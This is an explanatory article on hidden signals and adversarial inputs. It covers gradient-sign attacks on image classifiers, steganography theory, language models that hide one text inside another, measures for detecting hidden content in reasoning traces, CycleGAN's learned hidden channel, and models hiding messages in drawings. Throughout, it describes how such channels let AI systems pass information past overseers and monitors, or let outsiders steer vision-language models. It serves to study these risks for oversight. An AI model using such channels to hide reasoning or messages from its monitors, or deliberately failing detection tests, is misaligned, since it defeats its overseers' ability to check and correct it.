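# Gaps between machine and human perception as channels for hidden signals and manipulation

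## How a machine and a person can see different things in the same image

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a probability for each label on a fixed list, such as "vase", "cat" or "truck". *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024) shows a photograph of a vase of flowers that a classifier labels correctly, beside a copy with a faint pattern, much like random speckle, over the whole picture. The classifier labels the copy "cat" with high confidence. To a person, the two pictures look almost identical, and both show a vase.

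A digital colour picture is a grid of pixels, each stored as three numbers from 0 to 255 that give the strength of red, green and blue. An alteration like the one to the vase can succeed even if no number changes by more than 2.

The vase illustrates a *perceptual gap*, a difference between what a machine and a person register, or act on, in the same input. The speckle is a *hidden signal*, information in an input or output that affects one kind of observer and goes unnoticed by another. A *perturbation* is a small, deliberate change to an input, usually to its pixel values. The *perturbation budget*, written ε (epsilon), is the most any pixel value may change, so ε = 8 allows each value to change by up to 8 levels out of 255. An *adversarial image* is one that has been perturbed so that a model misreads it.

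A pattern that a model responds to but people overlook can carry a message as well as cause wrong labels. *Steganography* is hiding a message so that an observer does not suspect it exists. The ordinary-looking image, text or dataset that contains the message is its *cover*.

### Making an adversarial image

Szegedy and others reported adversarial images in 2013. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) described a method for making them that takes so little computation that anyone with a copy of the classifier could use it.

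The classifier computes a score for each label from the pixel values, and a fixed formula turns these scores into probabilities. For each pixel value, the attacker calculates how fast the score for "cat" would rise if that value rose slightly. The full list of these rates is the *gradient*. Training a network requires almost the same calculation, so standard software can compute the gradient in a single pass. The attacker then uses only the sign of each rate, raising the pixel value by ε, the largest change allowed, if the rate is positive and lowering it by ε if the rate is negative. This way, every change pushes the "cat" score up.

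Goodfellow and colleagues write the perturbation as

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)),

where x is the image, y its correct label, θ the network's internal parameters and J the cost, a measure of how badly the network does on that label. Raising the cost makes the correct answer less likely without specifying what should replace it. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, call this an untargeted attack; a targeted attack instead raises the probability of one chosen wrong label, as with the vase and "cat". Later attacks take many small steps, recompute the gradient after each one, and pull back any value that has strayed outside the budget.

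In the best-known demonstration, a neural network labelled a photograph of a panda "panda" with 57.7% confidence and an altered version "gibbon" with 99.3%, according to KDnuggets' *Breaking neural networks with adversarial attacks* (2019).

### How many tiny changes add up

A model with two classes and a purely linear score shows why such small changes are enough. Let the pixel values x₁ to xₙ run from 0 to 1, so that a change of 8 levels is 8/255, or about 0.031. The model multiplies each value by a weight and adds up the results:

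s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b.

The model then converts the score s into a probability of "cat" by the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). In this model, the gradient of the score is the list of weights. The attacker adds ε to a pixel value if its weight is positive and subtracts ε if it is negative, so each change raises the score by ε times the absolute value of that weight. If there are n pixel values and the average absolute weight is m, the score rises by ε × m × n.

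A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. With an average absolute weight of 0.001 and a change of 8/255 per value, the score rises by

150,528 × 0.001 × 0.031 ≈ 4.7.

Suppose the score starts at −2.36, which the formula converts to a 9% probability of "cat". The perturbation raises the score to +2.36 and the probability to 91%. Each pixel value contributes very little, moving the score by about 0.00003 on average.

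The direction of the changes matters far more than their size. If the attacker tossed a coin to decide whether to raise or lower each value, the contributions would mostly cancel. With weights of equal size, the score would typically move by about 0.012, and the probability of "cat" by a tenth of a percentage point. A viewer would see the same amount of speckle in the coin-toss version as in the adversarial one. The number of values also matters, and in an image of 32 by 32 pixels, with 3,072 values and the same average weight, the adversarial change moves the score by only about 0.1.

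Goodfellow and colleagues describe the effect as a sort of "accidental steganography", in which the model responds to whatever lines up with its weights, even when other signals in the picture are much stronger. It is accidental because nobody planted a code in the classifier. They tested this on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. A perturbation of a quarter of the full brightness range, about 64 levels, raised the error rate to 99%. The change is easy to see, but people can still read the digits, and the added pattern looks nothing like the difference between a 3 and a 7.

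Modern networks are not linear, so the worked example only partly explains them. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption that a network behaves linearly around a given image. It found that the network's response bends more along the adversarial direction than along a random one, the opposite of what the linear explanation requires. The example still shows how many small changes can add up to a large one, but it doesn't explain why a network trained on ordinary photographs should give weight to patterns that no person uses.

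### Non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that those patterns are real regularities in the data. Training rewards a classifier only for correct labels, so it can learn to use any pattern that predicts the label as well as a tail or a pair of ears does.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, such as a measure of how furry the picture is. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is *useful* if it agrees with the label on average, meaning that the mean of y·f(x) is above zero. It is *robustly useful* if the mean stays above zero even when an adversary picks the worst permitted perturbation for every image. A *non-robust feature* helps predict the right label, but a tiny perturbation can make it point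 to the wrong one.

Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They trained an ordinary classifier, then perturbed each training image until the classifier gave it a different label. They limited the total size of the change to the equivalent of roughly 2 levels per pixel value if spread evenly. They then gave each image its new label, so a dog that the classifier now classified as a frog was labelled "frog" in the training set, though a person would still see a dog. They trained a new classifier from scratch on these apparently mislabelled images and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

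With randomly chosen new labels, the new classifier got 63.3% of the test photographs right, against 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. In a harder version, each class had its own fixed wrong label, so all dogs had one wrong label and all ships had another. Anything the new classifier learned from the visible animal or vehicle would then lead it to the wrong answer on the test, yet it still scored 43.7%. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that people cannot see but that help to recognise real members of a class, such as frogs.

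The result also explained why an adversarial image made for one network often fools another. Networks trained separately on similar data tend to pick up the same non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled images. The designs that learned the most from those images were also fooled most often by adversarial images made for the original network.

The 2019 experiment has held up. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated it in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) and obtained 62.0% and 33.4%. The broader claim has needed more revision. Ilyas and colleagues had conceded in a footnote that adversarial images might also have other causes, and Crawford and colleagues measured how often they do. For each adversarial image that fooled a network, they checked whether it also shifted the output of four other networks, identical except for their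 random starting point. They counted an image that barely shifted the others as an "adversarial bug", which exploits a blind spot in one particular set of weights. With the cut-off set at a tenth of the shift that a real change of class produces, bugs made up 64% of successful attacks at ε = 1, 40% at ε = 3, 15% at ε = 5 and almost none at ε = 8. The cut-off is a matter of choice and there is no sharp boundary between the two kinds, but the share of bugs falls steeply as ε grows. This matters for hidden channels because a signal built on features of the data can reach many models, while one built on a bug may reach only the model whose weights the sender knows.

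Researchers also disagree about whether non-robust features count as knowledge about the objects in an image. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained networks by methods that use no labels, such as filling in missing patches of a picture. Images stripped down to non-robust features were of little use with these methods. On CIFAR-10, the worst-performing method kept 31% of the accuracy it reached with normal images, compared with 79% for images that held only robust features. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are closer to shortcuts tied to one way of training. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) suggest that many of these features may be less alien, responding to small fragments of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers.

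A rival explanation, from Gorton and Lewis (2025) in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, is that networks represent more features than they have neurons, so the features overlap and interfere. An attacker can then change one feature by slightly changing many unrelated ones that overlap with it. The two accounts may be compatible. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, built toy networks that had to store 100 features, 30 strong and 70 faint, in 20 dimensions. Training on adversarial inputs made the networks drop exactly the 70 faint ones. Because Elimadi made the "non-robust" features faint by design, the result is suggestive at best for real networks.

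Training on adversarial images is also the usual remedy. It produces a *robustified network*, which small perturbations no longer fool easily but which still does not see as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested four strong robustified networks, which still labelled 42% to 62% of images correctly under attack at ε = 4. They generated 1,008 pictures, each of which two of the networks assigned to different classes, and gave 60 people a *forced choice*, in which a participant must pick one of the offered answers. The majority view of other participants predicted a person's choice about 86% of the time, while each network predicted it about 50% of the time. Because two of the networks disagreed on every picture, their average score had to be 50%, so the informative result is that none of the four did better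 than the rest. Seventeen other robustified networks, which were not used to make the pictures, provide a fairer comparison. They agreed with people 67% of the time, and people agreed with one another 81% of the time. The pictures were chosen to provoke disagreement, so the gap on everyday photographs is probably smaller.

Training on more data has not closed the gap either. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared 36 classifiers trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images and found that the gains in robustness level off as the data grows.

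### Three ways a signal escapes people

Some signals are too faint for people to see. The panda image is an extreme case. KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* explains that the experimenters changed the high-precision numbers fed into the network by so little that the ordinary 8-bit version of the picture stayed the same. Someone inspecting the saved picture would not have found the signal, because the file did not contain it.

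Other signals are visible but look like noise or decoration. At ε = 16 or 32, a perturbation can show up as grain or faint ripples. Veerabadran and colleagues write that casual observers who notice such marks treat them as irrelevant. A sharper screen would not help, because these observers already see the marks but misjudge their importance.

The third kind is statistical and appears only across many examples. In the relabelled CIFAR-10 collection, a dog captioned "frog" looks like a clerical error. The rule connecting the faint pattern to the caption can be detected only across thousands of images, so a reviewer could not find it by studying any one of them. A signal can belong to more than one kind. The patterns in this collection, for example, were also very faint.

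### Three routes

One model can hide information in its output that another model can read but people don't notice. For example, computer-generated maps can contain hidden details of the aerial photographs they were made from. Training data can also carry hidden signals. In *subliminal learning*, a *student* model trained on data generated by a *teacher* model acquires one of the teacher's traits, even though the meaning of the data has nothing to do with that trait. This can happen without anyone intending to send a signal.

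An outside party can influence a model by altering an image or document that the model will later process. The attacker often needs no access to the model, because perturbations carry over from one network to another. Such attacks still work on commercial *vision-language models*, which take both images and text as input. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) got GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to describe a different scene in 70% to 97% of trials at ε = 16, but in at most 26% at ε = 4.

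An image perturbed to fool a set of neural networks can also influence people. When people view the image and must choose between given answers, their choices lean slightly towards the networks' answer.

*Oversight* means people, or tools acting for them, checking what an AI system receives, produces and does. Hidden signals defeat it in three ways. One model hides a message to another in output that the overseer approves, an outsider hides a signal to a model in input that the overseer thinks is harmless, or a signal aimed at people changes the overseer's own judgment.

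*Goal alignment* means an AI system pursues the aims its developers and users intend, and *perceptual alignment* means it relies on the same features of the world as people do. Which of these failures of oversight would remain if a system had complete goal alignment but not perceptual alignment?

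## What theory says about how much can be hidden and from whom

In 1983 Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, posed the *prisoners' problem*. Two accomplices in widely separated cells want to plan an escape. They can communicate only through messages carried by the warden's agents, and the warden delivers a message only if the warden can read it and it looks harmless. An encrypted letter would give them away, so they must hide the plan inside messages the warden will deliver. They share a *key*, a secret that the warden does not have. In AI, the warden is the overseer, and the prisoners may be two models, or a model and an outsider.

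Simmons's warden also hoped to forge messages, so the prisoners insisted on adding check digits that would prove a message genuine. As Simmons explained in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, they could use some of those digits to carry a secret message without changing the open one, though this weakened the protection against forgery. With 20 binary check digits, for example, a forger who guesses succeeds about once in a million attempts. If the prisoners use 8 of those digits for the secret message, the forger succeeds once in 4,096 attempts.

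A warden may also alter what passes through. During the Second World War, US postal censors moved the hands of watches in the mail and reworded telegrams. After one censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased", the reply was "is father dead or deceased?" Most of the theory assumes a *passive* warden, who reads everything but doesn't alter it.

### Measuring how well a message is hidden

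Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, gave a precise meaning to "looks harmless". An honest sender produces each possible cover x with some probability P_C(x). A sender who hides messages produces it with probability P_S(x). The warden sees an object and must decide which kind of sender it came from. Cachin measures the difference between the two distributions by their *relative entropy*, also known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

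D = Σ P_C(x) · log₂ [P_C(x) / P_S(x)],

where the sum runs over every possible x. The smaller D is, the more secure the scheme. At D = 0 the two distributions are identical and the scheme is *perfectly secure*: neither a statistical test nor a human reader can do better than guess.

Suppose each symbol of the cover is a single bit that equals 1 with probability 0.6. The sender encrypts the message, which makes it look like a series of coin tosses, and overwrites the cover with it. Each bit now equals 1 with probability 0.5, and the divergence per symbol is

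0.6 · log₂(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 · log₂(0.4/0.5) ≈ 0.029 bits.

For independent symbols the divergences add up, so 1,000 symbols give about 29 bits.

Cachin's measure, D, limits what any detector can achieve. A detector that never raises a false alarm must miss at least a fraction 2⁻ᴰ of the hidden messages. That minimum is 98% for one symbol but only about one in 500 million for 1,000 symbols, which is too small to offer useful protection.

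The true figure can be far above this minimum, as it is here. An honest sender could produce any string of 1,000 bits, however rarely, so a warden who must never accuse an honest sender can never raise an alarm and misses every hidden message. A warden who tolerates a rare false alarm does much better. The honest sender's strings contain about 600 ones, while strings that carry hidden messages contain about 500. If the warden raises an alarm at any count below 550, fewer than one honest string in 1,000 triggers a false alarm, and fewer than one hidden message in 1,000 goes undetected.

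### Why a large capacity does not make a message safe

A colour image of 1024 by 1024 pixels contains 3,145,728 values. A sender who overwrites the last bit of each value changes it by at most 1 on a scale of 0 to 255, and can hide 3,145,728 bits, or 393,216 bytes, in the image. At six bytes per English word, that is about 65,000 words, the length of a short novel.

*Hiding data inside images using orthogonal moments* (2019) calls the number of bits that fit into an image its *embedding capacity*, and the number that fit with a negligible chance of detection its *steganographic capacity*. The second is smaller, mainly because hiding data can change how often each pixel value occurs. In a real photograph, many more pixels may have the value 100 than 101. Replacing the last binary digit of each value with a random one turns 100s into 101s and 101s into 100s until the two are about equally common.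 A person sees nothing odd, but a program that counts the values can detect the change.

According to the *square root law*, a sender who imitates the cover imperfectly and sends n images must keep the total message proportional to √n, or the warden will almost certainly detect it (*Information Forensics and Security*, 2023). The amount such a sender can safely hide therefore grows more slowly than the number of images.

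The biased bits show where the square root comes from. If the sender uses the key to pick a fraction r of the symbols and overwrites only those, the probability of a 1 falls from 0.6 to 0.6 − 0.1r. The divergence per symbol is about 0.03 × r², because the effect of a small shift grows with its square. Hiding 32 bits in 1,000 symbols gives a total divergence of about 0.03 bits. A warden who is equally likely to face either kind of sender would judge correctly at most about 55% of the time. With 4,000 symbols, the sender can hide 64 bits at the same total divergence. *Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia* (2021) gives the same rule for images and other media, where a cover four times as large holds only twice the message at equal risk.

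The law holds only under certain assumptions. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) recommends taking it "with a pinch of salt", because in some models, including those of perfectly secure schemes, the amount that can be hidden safely grows in direct proportion to the size of the cover.

Compression reduces capacity further. The JPEG format describes each block of 8 by 8 pixels as a mixture of wave patterns and rounds off their strengths. This discards fine detail that people hardly notice, including a message hidden in the last binary digits. The sender could hide bits in the rounded strengths instead, but many of these are zero and offer little room. The compressed file may also be smaller than 393,216 bytes, and no file can carry more information than its own size.

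### What generative models changed

The sender must know the distribution of honest covers to reach D = 0, but nobody knows the exact probability of a holiday photograph or a letter. In *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* (2009), Filler, Ker and Fridrich considered it unlikely that anyone would ever build a perfectly secure system for covers as complex as digital media.

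Generative models removed part of the obstacle. A language model writes text one *token* (a word or a fragment of one) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. If the honest cover is text from that model, its full distribution is available. *When Provably Secure Steganography Meets Generative Models* (2018) pointed out that even a model that does not reveal its probabilities can help by supplying samples from the right distribution.

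The biased bit shows how a sender can use a known distribution. If the next bit of the encrypted message is 1, the sender sends 1. If it is 0, the sender sends 0 with probability 0.8 and 1 with probability 0.2. A 1 then appears with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, as in the honest cover. A recipient who sees a 0 knows that the message bit was 0, but one who sees a 1 can be only five-sixths sure that it was 1. The sender can use later symbols to remove the doubt, adjusting the rule so that the frequencies still match. Each symbol carries about 0.61 bits this way. More complex rules that encode long blocks together can approach 0.97 bits per symbol, so perfect concealment can reduce the sender's capacity by as little as about 29 bits per 1,000 symbols.

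A rule that links two distributions in this way while leaving each unchanged is called a *coupling*. In *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling*, Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues (2022) proved that a scheme is perfectly secure if and only if it comes from a coupling, and that the coupling with the least joint randomness carries the most information. They tested a practical version on models that generate text, speech and small images, hiding random strings of 80 bits. In each case the divergence was no larger than the computer's rounding error, while earlier methods generally produced divergences many orders of magnitude larger.

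"Perfect" here means matching the model's distribution, so a warden who expects human writing may still notice that the text reads like a machine's. An overseer who expects AI output has no such clue. The proof also assumes a passive warden, who reads the text without changing it. A warden who reworded the text could destroy the message. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) notes that in practice the method makes occasional errors and needs heavy computation when the model has a large vocabulary. Capacity may also be shrinking, because little can be hidden when the next token is nearly certain, and *Shifting-Merging* (2025) reports a trend towards less randomness in the output of language models.

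*LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length* (Norelli and Bronstein, 2025) shows most clearly how much ordinary-looking text can hide. The paper uses a language model with 8 billion parameters, small enough for a laptop, to hide one readable text inside another with the same number of tokens. For example, a post praising a political leader can contain a complete post attacking the same leader, and anyone with the key can recover the hidden post exactly. Such hidden text can pass an automated monitor that judges only the visible wording.

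To check how natural the covers were, Norelli and Bronstein hid three real Reddit posts in 100 different covers each and used a language model to estimate each text's probability. The covers' probabilities fell within the range for 1,000 real posts of equal length. The covers were usually less probable than the posts hidden in them, so comparing the two probabilities could often identify the original, though a warden would normally see only the cover. Norelli and Bronstein do not claim security in Cachin's sense because they consider language models' probabilities too unreliable to support a formal guarantee.

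Ordinary prose can be hidden in a cover text of the same length without breaking the limits on capacity, because it is so predictable that it contains much less information than its length suggests. When Norelli and Bronstein tried to hide a random-looking string of letters and digits, the cover text came out as gibberish.

### Defining hidden content by who can use it

Cachin's definition is hard to apply to a *reasoning trace*, the notes that a language model writes on the way to an answer. To collect a sample of honest traces, an overseer would first have to know which traces contain hidden content. Ordinary traces also vary a good deal from model to model. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by looking at what readers can do with a message. A hidden escape plan, for example,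 matters only if it changes what the prisoners do.

The overseer chooses a task and compares two readers. The *Receiver* may know the code. The *Sentinel* is a trusted reader of similar ability that does not. Each attempts the task with and without the message, and the message's *usable information* for that reader is the improvement in the best score the reader can achieve:

I = (best average score with the message) − (best average score without it).

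The *steganographic gap* is the Receiver's usable information minus the Sentinel's. Dividing by the Receiver's gives a normalised version,

1 − I_Sentinel / I_Receiver,

which is the share of the useful content that only the Receiver can use. The calculation needs no sample of honest messages, because both readers receive the same message and the Sentinel provides the point of comparison.

In one experiment, Anwar and colleagues trained a model to track a coin through a series of flips and to write "Sun" or "East" for heads and "Moon" or "West" for tails. Its notes raised its own accuracy by 52 percentage points. A Sentinel that had learned only "Sun" and "Moon" gained 37 points from the same notes, so the normalised gap was 1 − 37/52, or 0.29. The gap was 0.92 for a Sentinel that had learned no code words.

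There is no gap when every reader can decode the signal. Anwar and colleagues trained another model to summarise loan applications, using data in which the applicant's nationality decided the outcome. The model learned to signal the decision through a positive or negative tone. An untrained copy predicted the decision from the summaries just as accurately, at about 88%, so by this definition the summaries hid nothing about it.

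Cachin's definition is a special case in which the task is to say whether a message contains anything hidden, and the Receiver always knows. With a single biased bit from the earlier example, the Receiver is right 100% of the time and the Sentinel can be right 55% of the time. Guessing gives 50%, so the normalised gap is 1 − 5/50, or 0.9. With 1,000 bits, the Sentinel can detect the bias by counting the ones, and the gap falls almost to zero. With a perfectly secure scheme, the gap stays at 1 however long the message is. Inspecting the text of such a message would reveal nothing, but an overseer could still discover that it contains something hidden by finding a task on which it helps the Receiver but not the Sentinel.

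The difficulty is finding that task. Anwar and colleagues prove that for any finite list of tasks, a hidden message can exist that helps with none of them but does help with another. A message can also be useless until a later event. Suppose it encodes only whether the right answer matches the result of tomorrow's coin toss. Until the toss, the message doesn't help even a Receiver with the key, so a test today finds no gap. A Receiver that suspects a test could also fail it on purpose.

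The measure can also err in the other direction, because a Sentinel may miss something through lack of skill. In another loan experiment, one Sentinel judged only 48% of cases correctly from summaries in an unfamiliar style, compared with 100% for the Receiver. When Anwar and colleagues had the Sentinel first rewrite each summary in its own style, its accuracy rose to 65%, which closed about a third of the apparent gap.

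Anwar and colleagues suggest that the Sentinel could be a human overseer. The steganographic gap would then measure the practical effect of a perceptual gap. Ilyas and colleagues perturbed CIFAR-10 photographs and relabelled them at random. The original classifier assigns each photograph its new label, while a person can only guess at it. The steganographic gap on that task would be large even if nobody meant to send a message.

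### From a possible channel to a used one

These results prove that hidden channels can exist, but not that an AI system will use one. The prisoners start with a plan, a reason to conceal it and a key, whereas a model would have to acquire the equivalents in training or receive them from someone. An overseer with a full copy of the model may also know whatever the model could use as a key. Subliminal learning shows that hidden transmission does not always require intention.

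Researchers can find it hard to tell whether a model has used a channel, even when they examine its output directly. In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) instructed three language models to hide private messages in 7,200 ordinary answers, then searched for the messages with a program. In 706 answers, the program reconstructed the message from word lengths or initial letters, in patterns that the instructions had not spelled out. It found no matches when the researchers paired 1,500 texts with unrelated messages, so the 706 matches are unlikely to be coincidences.

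Tailor and colleagues warn that a successful reconstruction does not prove that the model intended the encoding. The program can also miss hidden messages, because it tries only the patterns its designers thought of. A correct answer from the recipient does not prove that it read the hidden message either. When the researchers changed one character of the message in 58 texts, Gemini 3.5 Flash still gave the original version 44 times and the altered one four times.

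## Experiments in which networks passed information through images

*CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) described two neural networks that came to pass information through pictures that looked ordinary to a person, even though they had none of the advantages Simmons's prisoners started with. The networks developed this hidden signal during training, without anyone asking for it, because they could not have scored well otherwise.

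CycleGAN is a method for learning to translate one kind of picture into another without matched pairs. Chu and colleagues trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and about 1,000 maps, and it did not use information about which map showed the same place as which photograph.

Training adjusts two networks together. Network F turns a photograph into a map, and network G turns a map into a photograph. To make F's maps look real, training adds a third network, called a discriminator, that learns to tell them from real maps, and lowers F's score whenever the discriminator succeeds. A second discriminator does the same for G's photographs.

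A round trip must also return the original picture. If x is a photograph, then F(x) is the map that F draws from it, and G(F(x)) is the photograph that G rebuilds from that map. Training penalises any difference between x and the rebuilt version, and it applies the same rule to a map y that goes through G and then F. The total penalty, the *cyclic consistency loss*, is

‖G(F(x)) − x‖ + ‖F(G(y)) − y‖,

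where the double bars measure how far apart two images are. Without this penalty, F could draw a convincing map of some other town and still satisfy the discriminator.

### Why a map has too little room

A map leaves out most of what an aerial photograph contains. It may show a building as a flat grey shape whatever the colour of its roof, and it does not mark each tree, so a vast number of photographs share the same correct map. Chu and colleagues describe this as a difference in *entropy*, the average amount of information in an image of each kind. If G had only the visible map, it could generate a plausible roof but not the right one, and the penalty would stay high.

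The trained networks did much better than that. Photographs that were not in the training data came back nearly identical. One showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. F's map had solid grey there, yet G restored the dots in their exact positions. The same thing happened with nearly every photograph, and also when Chu and colleagues trained CycleGAN on other kinds of image.

A simple made-up code shows how a flat grey area can hold the missing dots. Suppose maps show buildings with a grey value of 200. F could write 199 wherever the roof is dark and 201 wherever it is light. A person would see an even grey, while G could learn to turn the 199s into dots. The code the networks actually learned was more complicated, but it also relied on small variations that do not change what a map shows.

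### Finding the pattern and damaging it

Chu and colleagues looked for the code using adaptive histogram equalisation, a standard technique that stretches the contrast around each pixel. In the toy code, it would turn the 199s nearly black and the 201s nearly white. In F's maps, it revealed a fine texture across areas that had looked empty. A real map treated the same way lacked this texture. F's hiding would therefore have failed Cachin's test, because a warden could have used this comparison to tell F's maps from real ones. The discriminator was meant to tell them apart, but its feedback was evidently too weak to make F remove the texture.

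The texture might still have been a harmless by-product, but if G depended on it, damaging the texture would damage the photograph. To test this, Chu and colleagues added random noise to the maps and measured how much G's output changed, averaging over 50 photographs. Noise with a standard deviation of 3 levels out of 256, which moves about two-thirds of the pixel values by 3 levels or less, was invisible to a person looking at the map but did nearly as much damage as any stronger noise.

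The kind of noise mattered as much as its strength. Noise did the most damage when each pixel changed independently of its neighbours. When Chu and colleagues smoothed the noise slightly, so that neighbouring pixels changed together, the damage quickly dropped to its minimum. G could therefore still reconstruct the photograph after faint, broad changes to the map, but not after fine ones. Most of the information about the photograph was in a faint *high-frequency* pattern, one that varies sharply from pixel to pixel, and little was in the larger shapes that a person recognises as roads and buildings. Saving the map as a JPEG file, which discards fine detail, also destroyed the reconstruction.

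Chu and colleagues also edited the hidden content. They started with a photograph that included a grass field and made two altered copies, each with one tree added in a different place. F drew a map of all three. Subtracting the original map from each of the others left the pattern that F had used for each tree, Δ′ and Δ″. The researchers then added both patterns to the original map. G produced a photograph with both trees and no unexpected flaws, although F had never drawn a map of a field with two trees. In symbols,

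G(F(x) + Δ′ + Δ″) ≈ G(F(x)) + (effect of Δ′) + (effect of Δ″).

Changes this small simply add up, much as they do in a linear classifier.

Two further observations count against a simple code with one symbol for each object. The pattern for a single tree spread far beyond the tree's position on the map, though G still drew the tree when Chu and colleagues masked the distant part. When they added a tree's pattern to a completely different map, G did not always draw a tree and sometimes produced visible flaws. The meaning of a pattern depended on the map around it, so an overseer who had worked out the pattern for a tree on one map could not rely on finding the same pattern on the next.

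### A receiver that learns to be fooled

G's sensitivity to faint patterns also left it open to outsiders. Chu and colleagues chose a photograph x* that they wanted G to produce and an unrelated map to start from. They then adjusted the map's pixel values step by step to make

‖G(y) − x*‖

as small as possible, where y is the altered map. Attackers make adversarial images for classifiers in much the same way, except that they aim for a wrong label and not for a whole picture. Almost any starting map worked, and the altered map looked the same as the original.

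The quantity in that attack closely resembles the round-trip penalty ‖G(F(x)) − x‖. An outside attacker searches for a map that makes G produce a chosen photograph. During training, F has to generate such a map for every photograph it receives, and the penalty favours the same kind of solution. This is why Chu and colleagues compare CycleGAN's training to a continual adversarial attack on G. Unlike an attacker, who has to search again for each picture, F learns to produce a suitable perturbation in a single pass.

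Unlike a classifier, whose owner wants it to resist attack, G scores better when F's attack succeeds. Training therefore makes G more and more sensitive to the faint patterns that F produces, which explains why the channel worked so well. Chu and colleagues found direct evidence of this. As training went on, an outside attacker needed smaller and smaller changes to a map to make G produce a chosen photograph. Earlier attacks on variational autoencoders, another family of image-generating networks, had needed changes that a person could notice.

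The prisoners had to start with a message, a shared key and a reason to hide the message, whereas F and G acquired all three through training. The round-trip penalty gave F a message to send. F and G learned together from the same penalty, so they developed a common code, which served as their key. The discriminator made concealment necessary, because a map with every roof and tree painted on it would have helped G but would not have passed for a map.

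To remove the pressure to hide information, Chu and colleagues proposed giving the map a fourth channel beside red, green and blue, where F could store the extra detail openly. They also thought that preventing the networks from hiding information might lead them to learn more meaningful correspondences between photographs and maps. They warned more broadly that in any training scheme that feeds one network's output into another, one network may take advantage of the other's sensitivity to adversarial inputs.

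### Messages hidden in drawings on request

F and G could understand each other because they had trained together on a single task. By October 2026, general-purpose models could pass messages through pictures with no joint training and no agreed code, though the evidence comes from models that researchers had told to do so. In *How does Fable 5.1 hide messages in images?* (2026), Kezin, 13ryanC and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 fifty short texts and asked it to hide each in a drawing. Fable draws by writing SVG, a text format that lists shapes with their positions, sizes and colours. A browser displays the SVG as a picture. The texts were in 15 languages and included names, quotations and instructions, according to Arab 48's *الذكاء الاصطناعي يبتكر طرقًا لإخفاء المعلومات داخل الصور دون اتفاق مسبق* (2026).

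The prompt asked for an ordinary-looking image and did not specify a method. Fable was not allowed to write the text anywhere in the picture. A second session of Fable, with no memory of the first, received a screenshot and had to say whether it contained a message and, if so, what the message was. Clubic's *Une IA d’Anthropic cache un message dans les étoiles* explains that the researchers withheld the SVG file because models decode it easily.

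The second session recovered 39 of the 50 texts. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra recovered 44 from the same drawings. When the researchers reversed the roles and had Astra hide messages in 50 drawings of its own, Fable recovered 42. Luck cannot explain these results, since one of the texts alone was 40 characters long.

Astra's lead of five is weaker evidence. In the case most favourable to Astra, it would have read every drawing that Fable read, plus five more. Even then, if the two models were equally good, all five disagreements would favour the same model about one time in 16. The experiment shows that a model from another company could read the drawings about as well as Fable, but not that it was better.

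Fable generally assigned each character of the text to one object in the scene and encoded the character in a visible property of that object. Kezin and colleagues sorted Fable's methods into five families, based on features such as height, tilt and colour. Height was the most common, used in 33 of the 50 drawings, 23 of which were night-time city skylines.

Clubic reports that Astra never chose height when given the same instructions. If both models had preferred the same code, each could have read the other's drawings by assuming the other had used the code it would have chosen itself. Since they preferred different codes, Fable and Astra must often have worked out the rule from the picture. The second Fable session did this by writing short Python programs to measure the objects, then looking for a single rule that turned the measurements into text.

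None of the codes was new. Dellinger (2026), in *Anthropic's AI Hid a Secret Message in the Stars*, notes that Morse code, which Astra often chose, is nearly 200 years old, but considers it notable that the models could choose a code and decipher one without instructions. Because there was no agreed key, anyone with a capable model and a reason to look can read the message as well as the intended recipient can.

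An overseer may not have that reason to look. Every reader in the experiment knew that there might be a message. Dellinger writes that the researchers explicitly told the models to look for one, and Clubic adds that the prompt also included an instruction to assume nothing. Outside the experiment, a user of the social network X had to ask very leading questions before Fable and Astra found the message in one of the published drawings. This single anecdote suggests that a model looking at a picture for another purpose may well miss a message it could decode.

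The recovery rates also don't measure false alarms, because all 50 drawings contained a message. Anyone checking millions of ordinary pictures for hidden text would need to know how often a model finds a message in a skyline that has none.

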